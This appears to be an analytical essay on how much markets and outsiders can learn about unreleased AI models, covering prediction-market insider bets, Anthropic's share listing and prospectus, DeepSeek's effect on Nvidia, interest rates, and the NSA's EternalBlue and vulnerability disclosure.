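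Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 Polymarket positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events since March 2023. Its criteria included the age of the account and the size of the bet. In one case, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new account bet that he would return and made over $16,000. The Altman bet is much weaker evidence of insider trading, because the press was already reporting talks about his return.

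In December 2025 a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The Deep View doubted that anyone at OpenAI would risk such a valuable job for a few thousand dollars.

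People noticed all these accounts partly because they won. Judging the browser bets would require knowing how many new accounts bet on the wrong outcome in the same 40 hours, because thirteen winners would be weak evidence of insider trading if a hundred similar accounts had lost.

### The Google engineer

The largest case involves an employee of an AI company, though the charges don't concern an AI model. On 27 May 2026 American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, over bets on the company's "Year in Search", its annual list of the people and subjects that users searched for most. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he bet $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

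The bets allegedly followed Google's internal data. The law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) says the trader first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when the data changed. Dubach says in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the account bought d4vd contracts at about 5 cents when the market put d4vd's chances at 0.2 per cent, which implies a price of 0.2 cents. Both figures could be right if the account's own orders pushed up the price.

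Most of the money must have gone on much less surprising outcomes. If practically all the bets won, he spent $2.75 million on contracts that paid out about $3.95 million, an average price of 70 cents per dollar of payout. Prices already implied that these outcomes were fairly likely, or at least did by the time he had finished buying.

Dubach also reports that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. Those bets would be a much closer match for the hidden models of 2026, but nobody has shown that they used inside information. The search charges are also unproven. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss them in September.

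### Rules and unsettled law

OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain and says the ban covers prediction markets. Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called betting with confidential information a serious breach of its policies. But WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* quotes the company as saying the tool he used was open to all employees.

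Kalshi bans trading by anyone who has material non-public information about the event, works for the organisation whose information settles the contract, or can influence the outcome. It applied the last rule to former congressman George Santos, who bet on his own attendance at the president's State of the Union address, according to its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). Kalshi banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, four times his profit. It had opened 200 investigations into possible insider trading in a year, according to CBS News' *Kalshi fines and suspends MrBeast employee for insider trading*. Polymarket rewrote its rules in 2026 to clarify its own restrictions. Sidley notes that in June one leading platform said it would make some users verify their employer before trading in the riskiest markets.

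Courts have not settled whether the criminal law covers these trades. Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The commodities fraud charge depends on whether his contracts were "swaps", a type of financial contract that federal regulators oversee. Under the relevant part of the definition, the event that a contract is based on must be associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. In November 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled at a preliminary stage that sports contracts on the exchange Novig did not qualify as swaps, according to The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026).

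Two weeks earlier, the same court had refused to dismiss charges against an American soldier accused of betting on the operation to capture Venezuela's president. The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge accepted the prosecutors' theory of insider trading but left for trial the question of whether the contracts were swaps. A major AI release should meet the definition of a swap more easily than a football match or a list of popular searches, since reports about Claude Mythos moved other companies' shares.

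Trading on a company's secret can be wire fraud only if the secret counts as the company's property. In 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had bought items before the site promoted them. The court held that confidential business information is property only if it has independent economic value to the company. Prosecutors therefore stress that Google keeps its search rankings secret to protect the value of a coordinated launch, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). They could make a similar argument about the launch date of an AI model.

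### How half a secret stays out of the price

Even an insider who trades freely has a reason not to reveal everything, because buying pushes up the price they pay. Albert Kyle modeled this in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). His simplest model has one round of trading. The insider knows what an asset is worth, other people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a dealer sees only the total of all orders. The dealer sets the price at the asset's expected value given that total.

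Suppose the uncertainty about the asset's value has a standard deviation of $20, and ordinary traders' net orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Kyle's formula gives the amount by which each extra share ordered moves the price:

λ = 20/(2 × 1,000) = $0.01.

An insider who knows that the asset is worth $20 more than its current price, and who orders *x* shares, expects to make

*x*(20 − 0.01*x*) dollars.

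| Shares the insider buys | Expected price rise | Profit per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $5 | $15 | $7,500 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 1,500 | $15 | $5 | $7,500 |
| 2,000 | $20 | $0 | $0 |

The insider's best order is 1,000 shares. It raises the price by $10 on average, which leaves half the secret unpriced. The dealer is pricing rationally. By Kyle's formula, the insider buys 50 shares for every dollar by which the asset is underpriced, so the insider's orders vary exactly as much as everyone else's. When the dealer sees a total of 1,000 shares, the best guess is that 500 came from the insider, which implies that the asset is underpriced by $10.

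On any particular day, the price may reveal much less. On about one day in six, ordinary traders sell more than 1,000 shares, and the price falls even though the insider is buying.

The price reveals the same share of what the insider knows however much ordinary trading there is. If ordinary trading doubled to 2,000 shares, the insider would buy 2,000, the price would still rise by $10 on average, and the profit would double to $20,000. The price reveals more when several insiders compete, because each is afraid that the others will buy first. When *N* of them know the same thing and compete in a single round, the price is expected to move by *N*/(*N* + 1) of the full amount. That would be 93 per cent if 13 separate people had been behind the browser accounts, but only half if one person had held all 13, because that person would have had no competitors.

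Kyle also studied trading over many rounds, where a single insider buys gradually and the price reflects everything the insider knows by the end. Buying gradually would suit an employee who knew a launch date months ahead. The reported bets on OpenAI's products came within days of the launch, perhaps because the date was not firm until then, or because the bettors didn't want to tie up their money.

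Unlike in Kyle's market, anyone on Polymarket can see which account placed each order. A large bet from a new account stands out, and other traders can copy it. Spagnuolo allegedly removed the username from his account after people online began to suspect that the account belonged to a Google insider.

### Measuring what leaked

A simple measure of how much information reached a price early is

leaked share = (price just before the news − starting price)/(final price − starting price).

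If a contract rises from 10 cents to 40 before an announcement and then pays $1, a third of the total rise (30/90) came before the announcement. Nechepurenko's *ForesightFlow* (2026) develops a leakage score for prediction markets, but such scores are hard to apply. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tried to apply a version to 18 contracts about that year's conflict between the United States and Iran, and only one had all the necessary data. Even with good data, a score can't distinguish an insider's purchase from an outsider's clever guess, as with the lithium shares of 1954.

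Some secrets have clearly stayed out of the price until very late. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes six new accounts that bought contracts in the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024, some for as little as ten cents, and made about $1.2 million. Whatever the source of these accounts' information, other traders still thought a strike was unlikely when the accounts began to buy.

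### When the secret is not worth selling

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a more general limit in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reflected all information, nobody could profit from it, so nobody would pay to collect it and prices would have nothing to reflect. Prices must therefore leave out enough information for informed traders to recover the cost of collecting it.

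In their model everyone can buy the same information at a cost *c*, and *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk. When some traders buy the information and others don't, both groups must do equally well, which requires

(uncertainty for those who see only the price)/(uncertainty for those with the information) = *e*^(2*ac*),

where uncertainty means the variance of the asset's value. If *ac* is 0.1, uninformed traders face 22 per cent more variance than informed ones. As the cost approaches zero, so does the difference.

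Employees of an AI company get much of their information free through their jobs, so the main deterrent to betting on it is the risk of punishment. If a bet has a 2 per cent chance of costing someone $1 million in lost pay and shares, the expected cost is $20,000, which is more than the four GPT-5.2 accounts made together. This supports The Deep View's doubts, though OpenAI's dismissal of an employee shows that at least one took the risk.

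Small markets may therefore contain little inside information because the profit from trading on it is too small. As markets grow, the possible profit grows too, which should attract more insiders. Dubach argues that this growth can reverse, because ordinary traders leave when they think they are betting against insiders. In Kyle's example, ordinary traders lose $10,000 on average, which is what the insider gains. If half their trading disappeared, the insider would buy 500 shares and expect to make only $5,000, but the price would move as much as before. The price would stop reflecting the secret only when the insider's expected profit was too small to justify the risk.

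Stricter rules raise that risk and protect ordinary traders, but they also make prices less informative about what AI companies are hiding. This seems a small loss for launch dates, since the public gains little from learning about a browser 40 hours early.

### Contracts that need a public answer

The Gemini 3.0 contract required a release to the general public and stated that private access would "not suffice". Contracts on leaderboard scores also depend on results that outsiders can see. The price therefore combines the chance that a company has a good enough model with the chance that, if it has one, it releases it in time. If the first chance is 90 per cent and the second is 30 per cent, a contract that pays $1 should cost 27 cents. Swapping the two figures gives the same price, so outsiders can't tell from the price whether the model is weak or the company is holding back a strong one.

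OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how even an insider could bet wrongly on a release. In early September 2026, an employee who knew that the model existed and was due in October might have bought contracts on an October release. The employee would have lost money because OpenAI cancelled the model.

These markets also give little warning. The release delay for Claude Mythos was 105 days, while the suspicious bets on OpenAI came between 40 hours and about a week before the launch. At 15 ECI points a year, a week of progress adds about 0.3 points. Outsiders could hardly have written a contract naming Mythos before the leak in March.

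A contract could ask traders to bet on whether a company will admit by a certain date that it had a particular capability. But if the company never admits it, the contract resolves to "no" even if the capability was real. Disclosure can also take decades. A contract written in 1973 on whether GCHQ had a practical form of public-key cryptography would have paid out in 1997. At 5 per cent interest, a guaranteed $1 in 24 years is worth 31 cents today, so even someone sure of the answer would have had little reason to pay more. The people who know most about a hidden model often also decide whether to disclose it, and Kalshi's rules would bar them from trading.

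Contracts could instead settle on a figure published by an outside evaluator, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. But these contracts would cover only what the company allowed METR to publish, and evaluators would also have inside information to sell.

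## Anthropic's share listing: what investors can know about unreleased models

A contract on a release date pays out only if something happens in public, but shareholders gain if a hidden model makes its developer more profitable, even if the company never announces it. Someone who knows about the model can therefore buy shares and wait. Investors couldn't do this with Anthropic until it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It was the first leading AI developer to list, apart from xAI, whose owner SpaceX had listed in June.

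### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June and made it public on 26 October. The prospectus has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. They can therefore defend holding back a profitable model more easily than most directors can.

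Anthropic told investors in general terms how it decides what to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will correctly identify the abilities it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", so even someone with all of Anthropic's test results for an unreleased model could underestimate it.

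Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) describes a September draft in which the company also explained that it can't stop releasing models for long, because new models drive customers' use of Claude and therefore revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a version for vetted organisations, on 9 November, the day before it announced a price range for the shares. The releases presumably narrowed the gap between its released and unreleased models shortly before the public could buy shares, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

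The most informative statement about internal use came in an amended prospectus on 2 November. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* describes as about twice the pace expected without much help from AI. Anthropic wrote that it might reach the threshold imminently, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It had not found any current model to be over the threshold, but was still evaluating the data. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic also admitted it had not always noticed earlier accelerations straight away.

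In the same amendment, Anthropic said its engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Its figure for the second quarter was eight times, but that was for a typical engineer. A few people running very large numbers of agents could raise the average without changing the typical figure much.

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace three days after the amendment. So two weeks before the listing, investors had both a warning from the company and an independent estimate of the speed-up. They also knew the speed-up mattered to the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

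Investors learned much less about the models themselves. News reports and commentaries on the prospectus mention no test scores or planned release dates for unreleased models, although Anthropic had given METR such scores in confidence. Anthropic also did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. It discussed trade secrets mainly in terms of the risk of theft. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions government hackers and people who might get hired under a false identity. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because methods described in a public filing would no longer be secret.

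Anthropic was far more specific about what it was buying. In November it reported contractual commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that the company had left the table of these obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing. Investors could now see what Anthropic had ordered but not what it was making, as with lithium in 1954.

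### From $83 to $115 and back

Withholding Claude Mythos in April, when Anthropic was valued at about $380 billion, did not visibly hurt the company. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought the decision could pay off in the long run. In May, investors bought shares privately at a valuation of $965 billion.

By early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. METR published its report the same day. If investors thought faster hidden progress made Anthropic more valuable, the fall in technology shares had a larger effect on their estimates.

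Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, then sold 980 million of them at $83, raising $81.3 billion. Business partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia added $26 billion in a private sale. The prices below come from The Paypers, WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) and later news reports. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives two valuations at the offer price, and the other valuations are scaled from those by share price.

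| Moment | Share price | Change from offer | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83 | – | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Highest price, 19 November | $115 | +39% | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | +17% | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
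| Close, 23 November | about $87.50 | +5% | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Midday low, 24 November | about $76 | −8% | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

The fully diluted value includes shares that the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with share options. Headlines about a $2 trillion company used this figure.

Buyers at $83 almost certainly did not know about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge withheld until 20 November, the day after trading began. Anthropic's shares were already down more than 6 per cent before trading opened that day (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*). The proof earns the company almost nothing directly, but it was striking evidence of what its internal models could do. Either investors didn't think this mattered for profits, or they worried more about the cost of AI.

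### What a listed company may keep to itself

American law does not require a listed company to publish every material fact, meaning one important to investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court said that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) it ruled that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission. Listed companies must publish accounts every quarter and report certain events, such as a change of chief executive, within four business days, but finishing an AI model isn't one of those events. Nasdaq's rules call for prompt disclosure of material information, but a company may delay if it can keep the information confidential and publishing it would harm the company's legitimate aims.

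A company's statements to investors must not mislead them. If Anthropic told analysts that Fable 5.2 was the best model it had ever built while a much better one was running internally, it would be lying. It could truthfully call Fable 5.2 its best publicly available model without revealing the better one. A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it knows that it already has. This may be one reason Anthropic admitted that it had noticed past accelerations late.

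The rules for a prospectus are stricter. Investors can sue a company for making a false statement in it, or for omitting a fact the law required, without showing that the company meant to deceive them. Congress gave listed companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but excluded first-time share offerings. Anthropic therefore had good reason to describe its risks at length and say little about any particular model that might never be released.

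Another rule, Regulation FD, bars a listed company from giving selected investors or analysts material information before it tells everyone. It makes an exception for people who agree to keep the information confidential, so a customer or evaluator can still test an unreleased model. But neither they nor the company's staff may trade on what they learn.

A mining case from the 1960s shows how these rules affect a share price. In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into an exceptionally rich deposit of copper and zinc in Ontario. It kept the find secret for five months while it bought the surrounding land, and several insiders bought shares during that time. In 1968, a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a legitimate reason for secrecy, but ruled that insiders had to either disclose what they knew or not trade.

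The share price rose from about $18 soon after the discovery to about $29 just before the announcement, and reached $58 a month later. By the measure of leakage used for prediction markets, a little over a quarter of the rise came before the announcement, and rumours and ordinary market movements account for some of that. If the insiders had obeyed the rule the court later set, the price would have reflected even less of the secret. Insiders who break the law also try to limit how far their trades move the price, as in Kyle's model.

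Many of Anthropic's employees work with unreleased models every day, which makes it awkward for them to sell shares. The Tech Portal reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders had to wait for up to 180 days. To prevent insider trading, companies usually let staff trade only at certain times, or under plans they set up when they had no inside information. If these precautions work, investors can't learn anything about the models from the trades.

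### The fall of 24 November

Anthropic's shares had fallen below $83 by 7:13 a.m. in New York on 24 November, before trading opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Mills reported the same day that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The timing alone does not show that investors were reacting to the hidden models.

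But the shares had already been falling. They lost 10 per cent in the two trading days between their first close on the 19th and the close on the 23rd, or about 5 per cent a day. In early trading on the 24th they were down 5.4 per cent, at $82.78, which was close to that average. By midday they were down about 13 per cent, a larger fall, but Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause was not immediately clear.

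Investors had other news to react to, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* describes much of it. Technology shares had been falling, and the previous week the S&P 500 had dropped far enough below its peak to count as a correction. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, days after removing him. Other AI shares rallied, but Anthropic's didn't. Huang strongly supports open-weight models, which compete with Claude on price. OpenAI had also published its training record on Sunday the 22nd, so Monday was investors' first chance to trade on it.

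Late on the 23rd a filing showed that Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had each sold shares worth over $280 million to the banks running the offering. The seven founders, including the two sellers, together owned nearly $150 billion of shares at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If they held equal parts, each sale came to about 1.3 per cent of the seller's holding. That makes the sales a weaker sign of bad news than their dollar value suggests, even though both sellers know what the company has in-house.

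The banks had also used their option to buy another 15 per cent of shares at the offer price. Banks normally sell these extra shares at the start. If the price then falls, they can buy them back in the market, which supports the price. Once they have taken the shares from the company instead, they no longer need to buy any in the market.

Some investors thought the fall needed no special explanation. The fund manager Peter Andersen said the shares had probably been overpriced when they came to market and were now moving to their true value. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that analysts at three firms remained positive. Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price, on their second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX's did so after about a month in 2026.

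It is unclear whether Mills's report should have raised or lowered the price. A better hidden model is good for shareholders if Anthropic can eventually sell it or use it to build something better, but bad for them if it is too dangerous to sell or brings stricter regulation.

Struby's method for the lithium shares would not help here, because three days of trading are too few to show how much the price normally moves. More data would eventually solve that problem, but it still couldn't show how much of one day's fall was due to each of several pieces of news that arrived within hours of one another.

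The exact time of Mills's report would help a little, because if it appeared after 7:13 a.m., it can't have caused the first drop. Microsoft's share price would be another check, since Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and the report was about both developers. Many such reports on different days would give better evidence, because the effects of other news would tend to average out.

### DeepSeek: published in December, priced in January

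Even if a company publishes everything, market prices may not react at once. On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the base model for its reasoning model R1, with a public technical report. The report stated that the final training run had taken about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to $5.6 million, far less than people thought leading American developers were spending. The report made clear that this figure left out earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, again with a detailed paper.

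Chip shares crashed on Monday 27 January. Nvidia fell 17 per cent and lost nearly $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors apparently feared that developers would need fewer chips. Yet V3's training cost had been public for a month, and R1 itself had been available for a week. If these were the important facts, the semi-strong form of market efficiency implies that the price would have moved when DeepSeek published them.

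One explanation is that few investors read technical papers, and those who did took weeks to convince the rest. Another is that investors learned something new over that last weekend, when DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, which showed that ordinary users liked it. A third is that the price was about right in December and wrong on 27 January. Nvidia's shares rose 9 per cent the next day and were above their old peak by the middle of the year, perhaps because cheaper models encourage people to use more AI, and so more chips. That recovery doesn't prove the January price was wrong, because much else happened to Nvidia in those months.

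Huberman and Regev studied a purer case in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001). On Sunday 3 May 1998, the *New York Times* reported a possible cancer treatment on its front page. Shares in EntreMed, a small company with rights to the treatment, rose from about $12 at Friday's close to about $52 at Monday's close. But *Nature* had published the results more than five months earlier, and the *Times* had reported them then on an inside page, so investors learned almost nothing new from the front-page story except that others were now paying attention.

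The weak response to METR's report therefore does not prove that faster progress inside Anthropic has no value to shareholders. Investors may not have read the report, or may have waited to see whether others cared.

### What interest rates can reveal

A company's shares depend on its competitors, costs and regulation as well as its models. The real interest rates that Halperin, Chow and Mazlish studied in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) depend on AI's effect on the whole economy. Their argument starts from a standard rule of growth theory, which, with a term for the risk of extinction, is

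real interest rate = ρ + θ*g* + δ.

Here ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 1, *g* is 2 per cent and δ is negligible, the rate is 3 per cent. If AI raised *g* to 30 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent.

Investors don't need to be sure of the outcome for long-term rates to rise. Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, and let *p* be the chance that transformative AI arrives well before then. If it does, the payment is worth almost nothing to people today, either because they will be so rich or because they will be dead. The bond is then worth only 1 − *p* times its normal price, which raises its yearly yield by

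−ln(1 − *p*)/30.

| Chance of transformative AI well before the bond matures | Extra yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

In early 2023 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.5 per cent. Halperin, Chow and Mazlish argued that this was hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain that transformative AI would arrive within a couple of decades. But a 10 per cent chance would have raised the yield by only about a third of a percentage point, which could easily be hidden by other influences on interest rates. The argument is therefore much stronger against near-certainty about short timelines than against giving them a modest chance.

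The link between AI and saving may also be weaker than the rule suggests. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. One would expect yields to rise if each release had made explosive growth or extinction seem more likely. Developers are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise yields even if no investor believes in transformative AI. The rising interest rates of November 2026 are therefore not clear evidence that investors believe in it.

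Private information weakens the argument only slightly, at least for hidden gaps of the size seen in 2026. Suppose outsiders' knowledge of the best models is eight months out of date, so they expect each development eight months too late. If they see a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI over 30 years, spread evenly across the period, correcting the mistake would raise that chance to about 10.2 per cent. The yield on a 30-year bond would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

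Suppose instead that a breakthrough changed the whole forecast, convincing a few hundred people at one laboratory that the chance was 50 per cent rather than 10. By the same formula, the bond ought to lose 44 per cent of its value. But its price would hardly move until other investors found out, because even if these people bet all their savings, their trades would be tiny in a market worth tens of trillions of dollars.

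## EternalBlue and the AI that governments hold

For more than five years the NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to break into computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not know about. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 *Washington Post* report in the *Daily Herald*, quotes a former employee who compared using the tool to fishing with dynamite. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, but the agency kept it secret.

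In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. When the NSA learned that EternalBlue had also been stolen, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. Four weeks later, hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. The US government later linked the hackers to North Korea. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers (SC Magazine) in at least 150 countries (Fortune, 2017).

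The leak gave outsiders a tool that the NSA had been using for years, although capability had not advanced in those weeks. The patch had already given skilled attackers a clue, because they could compare the old and new versions of Windows to find the flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), found that professionals typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working attack. At that pace, a good team could have built its own version before the leak, but the leak also gave the attack to people who could not have built it.

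The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's National Audit Office found disruption at at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and estimated that the health service had cancelled over 19,000 appointments. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. American computers mostly escaped WannaCry. The US armed forces had replaced much of their most vulnerable software while the NSA was using the flaw, so a leak in 2014 could have been far worse for them.

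### Why the NSA used it sparingly

A company that finds a cheaper way to train models can use it every day without making it less effective, but every break-in that uses a secret software flaw risks exposing the flaw. If one victim discovers the method and tells the software maker, the attacker can lose access to every target that installs the repair. Early versions of EternalBlue often crashed the computers they attacked, which could have alerted the victims. At that stage, a senior supervisor had to approve each target.

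Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when it pays to wait. Their model has two main quantities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that a secret attack will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work if the owner leaves it alone. What the owner could gain varies from year to year, so the owner sets a threshold and attacks only when the stakes reach it. If *q* is the chance of that happening in a given year, *G* the average gain when it does, and *w* the value today of a dollar next year, the attack is worth

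V = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*,

which gives

V = *qG*/(1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)).

The table sets *P* at 0.9, *S* at 0.45 and *w* at 0.9, and a die roll determines each year's stakes. In one column the stakes equal the roll. In the other they double with each higher number on the die, from 1 to 32, which is closer to international politics, where a few crises matter far more than ordinary years.

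| Attack on a roll of | Value, stakes from 1 to 6 | Value, stakes from 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| 2 or more | 6.3 | 19.6 |
| 3 or more | 6.5 | 21.7 |
| 4 or more | 6.4 | 23.8 |
| 5 or more | 5.6 | 24.6 |
| 6 only | 3.9 | 20.7 |

With even stakes, the owner should attack in four years out of six, but with the larger range, it should attack in only two. Low stealth also favours waiting, which fits the NSA's strict rules when EternalBlue was crashing computers. Low persistence favours attacking sooner. With even stakes and a persistence of 0.1, the owner should attack at once, because the flaw will probably be useless next year.

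The model includes only the owner's gains and losses. It would leave out the cancelled appointments in English hospitals, which added almost nothing to the NSA's own losses.

Secret software flaws used to last a long time. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 attack programs from 2002 to 2016 and estimated that the flaws they used lasted 6.9 years on average. Other people found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stock each year. If disclosure were the only way a flaw ended, the average life would be about 17 years, so most must have ended in other ways, such as when a new version of the software removed them by accident.

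AI should shorten how long these flaws stay secret. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic's partners and researchers scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. If AI can find the flaws an agency is saving, the agency has more reason to use them quickly or disclose them. But the flaws AI finds still have to be repaired. By 22 May 2026, the projects' maintainers had repaired only 75 of the estimated 530 flaws Anthropic had told them about, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

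### How the United States decides what to disclose

The US government has had a formal procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since 2010. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works. An agency that finds a flaw reports it and recommends disclosure or secrecy. Other agencies, including some that defend American networks, have five days to say how either choice would affect them, and a board votes if they disagree. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to tell the software maker. Otherwise the board reconsiders its decision every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using the flaw.

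The board compares the government's need for the intelligence with how widely people use the software and how much harm an attacker could do. It barely operated until 2014. Before then, the NSA itself reviewed the flaws it held, so the other agencies probably had little say in the early decisions to keep EternalBlue. A former senior official told the *Post* that the government chose to warn software makers after the first Shadow Brokers leak because the tools had lost much of their intelligence value.

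Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, said the government disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws it found, according to Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the only official count so far, of 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023. The board had kept ten of them secret in earlier years.

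If the other 29 were 91 per cent of that year's new flaws, the board kept only about three new ones while releasing ten old ones. Either the government's stock was shrinking or the board was keeping more than 9 per cent of new flaws. The published figures don't show which, because they omit the number kept. They also leave out flaws exempt from the process, which agencies buy under confidentiality agreements or receive from some foreign partners.

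The process covers only software flaws. An agency with a secret AI model would normally have to submit the flaws the model found, but not the model itself.

### When a state would hide an AI lead

A state has a strong reason to hide an AI capability that an opponent could counter. An enemy that learns a model can read its messages or predict its movements will change its behaviour. A government might also save such a capability for a war, when surprise is most valuable.

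A state may also keep its AI secret for fear that rivals will copy it. A rival that learns a training method can use it, and may search harder if it learns only that such a method exists. But a state can reveal what its model does without revealing how it built the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

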